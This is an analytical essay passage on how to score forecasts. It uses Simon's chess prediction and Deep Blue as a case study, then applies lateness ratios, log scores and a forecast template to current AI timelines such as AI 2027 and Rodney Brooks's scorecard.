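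Speed and knowledge are also hard to separate in a machine like this. In an ordinary chess program, every feature added to the evaluation slows the search. Deep Blue's chips took the same time however many features they checked, so thousands could be added without slowing the search. Hsu's priorities changed during the project. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his first goals had been to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, an earlier computer chess champion, a thousand times faster. By the time of the conference slides, the design philosophy included the line "Chip speed is secondary".

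Hans Berliner had spent years trying to make a program play chess like a person, so he had more reason than most to wish that Simon was right. He had studied how strong players remember positions after seeing them for two seconds. When they put a bishop on the wrong square, it was usually still on the right diagonal, so they were evidently remembering what the piece was doing. Berliner wanted to build programs on insights like this, but he still spoke of "the success of the brute force method" and doubted that anyone would try the human style again. He seems to me to have the stronger argument about Simon's forecast, which is a separate question from how Deep Blue improved in its last year.

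Daniel Dennett thought the contrast was exaggerated. In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Boing Boing, 2007), he argued that Kasparov's brain is itself a massively parallel search engine, with excellent ways of avoiding unlikely branches. He may be right, but Simon and Newell hoped to program exactly those ways of avoiding branches, and Deep Blue lacked them. Jonathan Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) put Kasparov's speed at two positions a second. Even if both players were searching, Deep Blue needed to search tens of millions of times as many positions.

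### Scoring the reasons separately

A scorer can clarify this dispute by writing down the causal claim and listing what it implies at each stage. For chess, the claim might be that programs that select moves by human rules of thumb will improve until one becomes champion, without needing enormous computing power. The rival claim is that a machine will win by examining nearly every sequence of moves to a certain depth and judging the resulting positions. The table compares the two claims.

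| What Simon's theory implied | What happened | Did the rival claim imply it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the human style would improve quickly in the early 1960s | No. By 1965 the Newell, Shaw and Simon program had gone five years without improvement | No |
| The strongest programs would ignore most legal moves | No, at least from about 1980 | No |
| The winner would examine a few thousand positions a move at most | No. It examined about 23 billion | No |
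| The winner would need a great deal of chess knowledge | Yes, about 8,000 features | Yes |
| The winner would search some lines much further than others | Yes, to about 40 half-moves | Probably |

The theory was right on two of the five points, but this count overstates its success because the rival claim did about as well on those two. No program can search to the end of most games, so anyone who expected search to win also expected it to need some way of judging positions.

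The scorer can allow for this by comparing how likely each outcome was under each claim. Suppose Simon's theory gave a 1 percent chance that the winner would need billions of positions, and the rival gave 90 percent. For extensive chess knowledge, the figures might be 99 and 90 percent, and for following some lines much further, 95 and 60. If these outcomes are independent under each claim, the scorer multiplies the ratios:

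(0.01 ÷ 0.90) × (0.99 ÷ 0.90) × (0.95 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.019

The evidence then favours the rival by about 50 to 1. If Simon's theory had given a 10 percent chance to a search of billions of positions, the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1. These probabilities are invented, and a defender of Simon would choose others. But to reverse the result, the defender would have to argue that the theory gave such a search a substantial probability.

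Simon did not write this list, and a critic could easily draw up one that he was bound to fail. Forecasters should therefore write their own lists when they make their forecasts. An early date for the first item would have been especially useful, because Simon and his listeners could have checked it by about 1962 and reconsidered the deadline with five years left.

### How much of the delay was computing power?

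The growth of computing power can explain the whole delay for a machine that plays as Deep Blue did. The calculation gives the number of times JOHNNIAC's speed of 15,000 operations a second would have to double to reach 126 million positions a second. That number depends on how many operations it takes to generate and judge one position, so the table includes three assumptions.

| Operations per position | JOHNNIAC's speed (positions a second) | Doublings needed | Arrival if speed doubles every 18 months | Arrival if it doubles every two years |
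|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 19.7 | 1987 | 1997 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 23.0 | 1992 | 2003 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 26.3 | 1997 | 2010 |

None of these dates is close to Simon's deadline of 1967. On the middle assumption, a computer that year could have examined about 500 to 1,500 positions a second, which would have been at least 80,000 times too slow.

Computing power can't be credited with a fixed share of the progress, because Deep Blue needed both faster hardware and ways to save work. Deep Blue's line of machines improved much faster than ordinary computers, from 50,000 positions a second in 1986 to 126 million in 1997, because its designers built special chips and ran hundreds of them together. Programmers had also found ways to reduce the search. Schaeffer lists several, including storing results for reuse and trying the most promising moves first. A method that cuts the search to a tenth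 helps as much as a machine ten times as fast.

Simon also cannot blame slow computers without giving up part of his theory, which implied that a program would not need fast ones. He could say that he had underestimated how much computing it takes to recognise patterns. He and Munakata suggested in 1997 that this may take more computing than anything else the human brain does, in which case 2,700 operations per position would have been far too few. That explains the delay well, but it replaces the claim that moderate extrapolation would be enough.

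Campbell told Horgan that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed that a machine would need to examine 100 million positions a second to come close to the champion. Forecasters in 1957 could get some of the figures from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and could look up how fast computers were. But they didn't know how deeply a machine would have to search to make up for its poorer judgment.

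Small differences in search depth can shift the predicted date by decades. With 30 legal moves per position and perfect alpha-beta pruning, a search of six half-moves examines about 54,000 positions. A search of 12 examines about 1.5 billion, or 27,000 times as many. If computing speed doubles every two years, closing that gap takes about 29 years. A careful forecaster who expected search to win could therefore have been wrong by as much as Simon was just by assuming that six half-moves would be enough.

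A 1957 forecaster could not have worked out that the machine would arrive in 1997, but could have made a conditional forecast, such as ten years if human rules of thumb turned out to be easy to program, and several decades if the machine had to rely on search. Simon gave only the first part of such a forecast.

Forecasters who know the right method can still get the date wrong. In 1990 Hsu, Campbell and two colleagues published a graph in Scientific American in which their machine's rating reached 3,200 by 1992, far above Kasparov's 2,800. When Horgan asked in 1996 why this had not happened, Campbell replied that they had never predicted it, and that the graph showed what would happen if present trends continued. Tan said that the project had taken longer than expected.

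### Trusting the next forecast

Simon predicted a machine chess champion within ten years, and his lateness ratio is the same whether the machine won by insight, calculation or luck. Someone who only wanted to know when to expect a machine champion can ignore how it played. The method matters when deciding whether to believe the forecaster about a different problem, because the forecaster will probably use the same theory again.

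Suppose a forecaster in May 1997 had been right about chess by extrapolating the speed of search, and had then applied the same method to go. Go has about 200 legal moves in a typical position, so searching 12 half-moves ahead with alpha-beta means examining roughly 88,000 times as many positions as in chess. If search speed doubled every 18 months to two years, a machine of Deep Blue's type would have been ready for go between about 2022 and 2030, and probably later, since go positions are harder to judge. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at least six years before the forecast date. According to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), AlphaGo used what it had learned to concentrate on the best positions instead of considering all possible moves.

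Simon's general idea did better here. A program that recognises promising moves and ignores most of the others is close to what he wanted in 1957, except that AlphaGo learned its patterns instead of getting them from programmers. By 1997 he and Munakata expected such systems to learn. They wrote that programmers could not supply all the patterns needed, and that recognition would gradually replace speed as the main tool. They recommended that chess machines learn from published games and from their own analysis. DeepMind's later AlphaGo Zero trained itself and beat AlphaGo. Simon and Munakata gave no date, so they get no credit for timing, and learning on this scale took a lot of computing power. But Simon's 1997 view of the method was a better guide than his 1957 view.

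Dreyfus also gave a reason that can be tested. On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, Dennett challenged him to name something that Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, would never do. Dreyfus answered that it would never understand natural language if its programmers relied on symbols and rules. He saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent. This is a much better forecast than his 1965 claim about all digital computers, because he specified which method would fail and which might work. The neural networks that now handle language well resemble the brain only loosely, and people still argue about whether they understand anything, but so far the results of the two methods have matched his forecast.

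## Applying the rules to current AI timelines

Many researchers now publish AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Simon's chess prediction took almost four times as long to come true as he allowed, but that alone may not justify multiplying the wait predicted in a current timeline by four.

### Multiplying by four

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gives dates for a milestone it calls the automated coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028, meaning he thought the milestone was as likely to come before then as after. That was a wait of about two and a quarter years. Multiplying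 it by four gives nine years, for a corrected date of about 2035. The same correction moves Lifland's median from mid-2030 to 2043.

The corrected date gets earlier as time passes, even if the forecast stays the same. If Kokotajlo keeps his median at mid-2028 for a year, the remaining wait shrinks to 15 months and the corrected date moves from 2035 to 2032 without any new evidence. The correction also magnifies every revision. At the end of 2025 his median was late 2029, which the correction turns into about 2041. Three months later he made his median about a year and a half earlier, and the corrected date became six years earlier.

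The factor of four comes from a single forecast, which people remember partly because it eventually came true. Ratios for other early forecasts range from about 1.3 for Turing's imitation game to ten or more for Gelernter's theorems in number theory. Simon's ten years were also an upper limit, whereas Kokotajlo's date is a median, so the same multiplier means different things for the two.

Simon also had only a few new programs to go on and no measure of how fast they were improving, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues extrapolate from trends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a simple method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for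 an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, that is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

This argument is much more explicit than Simon's, but it depends on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a study by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An April survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. If the other two estimates stay the same, starting from 1.04 delays the automated coder until spring 2030, and starting from 4 brings it forward to September 2027. A reader who distrusts the forecast can dispute the uplift estimate directly, which is more useful than multiplying the final answer by four.

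### Recent errors in both directions

Multiplying by four also assumes that forecasters are still too optimistic, but many recent ones have been too pessimistic. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent.

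A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the combined total, so AI as a whole improved less than the scores suggest. Still, the median expert had not expected that improvement for five years.

The experts were also too cautious about METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 expected the horizon at 80 percent reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos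 model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

A larger exercise points the same way as these two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

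A well-known missed forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, contained an error as large as Simon's. She forecast AI by estimating how much computing power it would need and when that would become affordable. A retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found her estimates of spending and computing prices roughly accurate. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by 200 percent. At her assumed rate, any given improvement would take ln 3 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 4.2, times as long as it did. This error pushed her forecast later, so multiplying the forecast by four would have made it worse.

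Other people were too early, especially those making bold public claims. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of mostly false to Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also records that Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, so he gets a penalty of 0.36 under the squared-gap rule. A different OpenAI system produced the Navier–Stokes proof the following September, so McLau could now say he was wrong only about the timing.

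A surprising benchmark score is not always a reason to change a timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a late timeline if they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close human-level AI is. The experts' errors on LiveCodeBench Pro are a reason to distrust their forecasts of programming ability, but weaker evidence about when they should expect AI to do everything else.

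### What the first generation's record can teach

Muehlhauser studied the history of AI forecasting in 2016 to find out whether it should change how people treat new forecasts. He had come across the view that because researchers repeatedly overhype AI, current projections are probably too optimistic.

He found less repetition in the history of AI forecasts than this view suggests. He dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as likely in the medium term, partly because the earlier failures had made them careful. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one specialised job for a business. Some of these worked, and by 1986 one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Someone who says that AI researchers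 have always promised human-level machines too soon is therefore relying mainly on one generation's forecasts.

That generation was also less optimistic than its famous quotations. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said between 20 and 50, and 42 percent said more than 50. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. Multiplying the predicted wait by four would have moved it to between 2052 and 2172.

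Muehlhauser also found that some of the quotations were misleading. Simon did say that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but in the same passage he explained that people would keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained a careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

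Muehlhauser also warns that a long list of forecasts can contain less evidence than it seems to. About 70 percent of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a group read the same work and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same errors.

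He guessed that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in the 1960s, but he could not be confident. His study therefore gives little support for applying a fixed correction for optimism, and more for reading each forecast in context and checking how its predictions are turning out.

### Grading AI 2027 before 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how AI might develop, and it includes many numbers. In its account of 2027, AI takes over programming and then improves itself until it far surpasses people. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He accepted that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. Scoring the whole story as right or wrong would be pointless, but a scorer can still estimate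 how quickly real events are following the path it describes.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did this in February 2026 for the predictions about 2025. For each number, they estimated a pace, with 1 meaning that progress was on schedule. These are some of the comparisons:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
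| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best model gained 2.5 points on the software test, about a fifth of the expected 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

The total depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They reasonably preferred the category averages, though these were lower, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of progress than what the systems could do.

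Some of the individual paces are just as uncertain. Coding time horizons progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they originally graphed, which contained an error. A scorer who sticks to the forecast as published has to use 0.66, while one who wants to evaluate the model would use 1.04.

Uplift raises a different problem, because the forecasters later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. Suppose they thought the uplift was 1.3 and predicted 1.5 by the end of the year, when it really rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift would have grown by the predicted amount, but measuring from the published starting point would show no progress. In a reply on the site Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that their figure of 17 percent for uplift was so low mostly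 for this reason. In the example, the forecast would be right about the speed of progress, but the mistake still counts against it because uplift ended the year below the predicted level.

In August, Lifland and colleagues regraded the scenario and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. Kokotajlo used 75 percent for his own forecast. AI progress may have sped up, but the list of predictions had also changed. The graders had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power in late 2025, most of which had been on pace. They also wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of public interest in AI, their biggest miss. The measure may well have been poor, but forecasters rarely question the measures on which they did well.

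They acknowledged other failures. The scenario has China's government combining its AI projects in mid-2026, but they had seen no sign of this. They also thought the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario describes. As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update.

### From pace to lateness

A pace can be turned into a lateness ratio if it stays constant. Suppose a forecast allows *T* years and progress runs at a share *p* of the expected speed. The event then takes *T*/*p* years, so the lateness ratio is

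(*T*/*p*) ÷ *T* = 1/*p*

| Forecast | Pace | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, graded in February 2026 | 65% | 1.5 |
| *AI 2027*, graded in August 2026 | 70–90% | 1.4–1.1 |
| Simon on chess, in hindsight | 25% | 3.95 |

The scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people, runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which is how Lifland and Kokotajlo get a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. At Kokotajlo's later figure of 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028.

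The figure for chess is different in kind because it is an average over the whole wait, which nobody could have calculated until the wait was over. Dreyfus's 1965 estimate would have implied an almost endless wait.

A constant pace is a strong assumption. Progress can slow because people solve the easy parts first or because money and computing power run short. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected spending on computing and staff to grow more slowly, and when they allowed for this, their takeoff estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That raises the lateness ratio from 1.5 to about 1.9, even though the evidence from 2025 is unchanged.

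Progress can also speed up, and the scenario depends on that. The typical trajectory that time horizons matched so well in February reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The Mythos preview was at 3.1 hours in May. Reaching 120 hours from there requires 5.3 doublings, which would take until early 2028 at four months each. So a forecast can be exactly on pace in its first year because the hard part, a sharp acceleration, comes later.

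The pace also depends on the scale used to measure progress. If a forecaster expects the time horizon to grow from one hour to 16 and it has reached four, it has gained three of the 15 expected hours, for a pace of 20 percent and a lateness ratio of 5. Measured in doublings, it has completed two of the expected four, for a pace of 50 percent and a lateness ratio of 2. The forecaster should choose the scale at the start, and doublings make more sense for anything that grows exponentially.

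### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, uses a simpler method. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have a "no earlier than" (NET) date, some have a "by" date, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He doesn't change the original wording, and when each date comes due he marks it as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

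In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he had expected someone to deploy a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, but decided that chatbots did not yet qualify. He did better in predicting that a "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counted large language models, which became famous in 2023, as that thing, though he admitted that he had had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date.

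A "no earlier than" (NET) date is much easier to get right than a "by" date. "NET 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028, in 2090, or never. Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and the share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. He calls this date solid but probably "wildly optimistic", so a prediction can pass his test even when he thinks the date was far too early. A long list of correct NET dates therefore shows that he resisted the hype, but not that he knew when anything would happen.

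A forecast is much more informative when it gives both an earliest and a latest date. Brooks predicted that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. The first date was right, but Brooks (2026) marked the second as too optimistic in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because one of the two companies in the business was building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights. Only five of his roughly 40 predictions have both kinds of date.

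In that mid-2026 update he also scored seven predictions early. One was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 large US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks could not see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. He had meant taxis with no human help, but he agreed to count services with remote operators, which made his prediction easier to refute. He is right that the remaining growth is implausible. Still, early verdicts can go wrong, as McDermott's did on chess. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster describes deciding that AI had disproved his prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, then finding the case more ambiguous than he had thought. A scorer who calls a result early should mark it as provisional and check it again on the original date.

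Brooks's results don't contradict those for *AI 2027*, because he writes mostly about machines that have to move around in the physical world. He has stressed that research, hype and large-scale deployment move at different speeds. A forecaster could underestimate how fast software will progress and overestimate how fast household robots will in the same year, which is another reason not to apply one correction to all AI forecasts.

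### Forecasts that keep moving

Forecasters who revise their dates create another problem for the scorer. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI forecasts, reports that in February 2026 the combined forecast of about 2,000 Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. It adds that expert medians have moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. That exaggerates how much any one group changed its mind, because 2033 is the Metaculus figure and the same table gives a later date for a survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

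A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters were slow to react to the evidence. If they expect to give AGI by 2035 a higher probability next year, they already have a reason to raise it today, so their revisions should be hard to predict. But a run of real surprises would look the same, so the pattern alone does not prove that they were careless. It also does not show that the newest median is correct.

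The AI Futures Project's dates got later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the change in April, including new models and a faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his rate of four months per doubling. So about a third of his 18-month revision could come from the lower requirement rather than faster progress. A scorer can still compare his old and new dates because he didn't change the definition of the milestone.

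In August the forecasters clarified that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such delays, but some of them had been assuming there would be none. Forecasts can legitimately have conditions, and anyone could have checked Simon's clause about the chess rules. It is much harder to check whether AI has developed as fast as it could have, and a forecaster whose date passes can nearly always find something that slowed it down.

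### A template for a scorable timeline

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by writing down a few things at the start. The table lists them, with an invented example for an automated coder dated August 2026.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Criteria and judge | Most of a panel of 15 software managers, named in advance, say that they would give up their programmers before their AI tools |
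| Conditions | Void if the law stops leading companies from training larger models for more than a year |
| Several quantiles | 15% by August 2027, 50% by May 2028, 75% by August 2031, 88% by August 2036 |
| Final cut-off | August 2046, with a 94% chance by then |
| Probability of never | 6% for "not by the cut-off" |
| Interim markers | Coding uplift of 3 by January 2027, 5 by June 2027 and 9 by November 2027, as measured by a named study |
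| Log of revisions | Every new version, with its date and reasons, kept beside the old ones |

The criteria need the most care. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder by a choice a company would make, but no company is likely to face that choice, so nobody can observe it. A scorer can record a panel's judgement instead. For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of its own panel will agree that it exists. Its definition also limits the cost to five times that of human labour, so a more expensive system would not count, however impressive it was.

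A forecast of "never" can't be scored directly because nobody can wait long enough, so the institute asks for the probability that AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gives 80 percent. If AGI does arrive, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Treating these as one person's forecast and multiplying by 0.8 gives 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in about 2057, later than the 2050 that readers are likely to remember.

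The markers in the example come from Kokotajlo's estimates of a starting uplift of 2 and a five-month doubling time. If the uplift had reached only 3 by November 2027, there would have been one doubling instead of three, which is a third of the forecast pace. At that pace, the 21 months to an automated coder would become more than five years.

A cut-off does not replace the earlier dates. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades its forecasts after one year. In 2023 it forecast that someone would spend $1 billion on training a single model, and it recorded a miss when nobody did so within the year. The forecast later came true. *Predictions* defends strict grading by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Under the template, the scorer would keep the miss and record the later success against the longer dates.

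To see how this works for a late arrival, suppose three forecasters fill in the template. The hedged forecaster gives the probabilities in the example. The confident forecaster has the same median but gives a much higher probability of success soon after it, and the cautious forecaster expects a longer wait.

| Chance of an automated coder by | Hedged | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 15% | 10% | 2% |
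| May 2028 | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| August 2031 | 75% | 95% | 25% |
| August 2036 | 88% | 99% | 50% |
| August 2046 | 94% | 99.5% | 75% |

The panel then agrees in August 2033 that an automated coder exists. That is seven years after the forecast, four times the 21-month median shared by the hedged and confident forecasters. Each forecaster's final log score is the log of the probability they gave to the period between August 2031 and August 2036.

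| Measure | Hedged | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness ratio | 4 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Log score in August 2031, with the event still pending | −1.39 | −3.00 | −0.29 |
| Final log score | −2.04 | −3.22 | −1.39 |
| Average squared error over the five dates | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

If the hedged and confident forecasters had given only their medians, as many people do, a scorer could not have told them apart. In their full forecasts, the hedged forecaster gave the correct period a 13 percent probability, while the confident one gave it 4 percent. The cautious forecaster scores best here, but would have scored worst if the automated coder had arrived in early 2028, with a log score of −2.81, compared with −1.05 for the hedged forecaster and −0.92 for the confident one.

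Now suppose that in August 2030 the hedged forecaster had moved the median to August 2034. The event came three years after that revision instead of the predicted four, for a lateness ratio of 0.75. That is a good forecast for someone with four more years of evidence, and it gets a separate entry in the log. The 2026 forecast keeps its score of −2.04.
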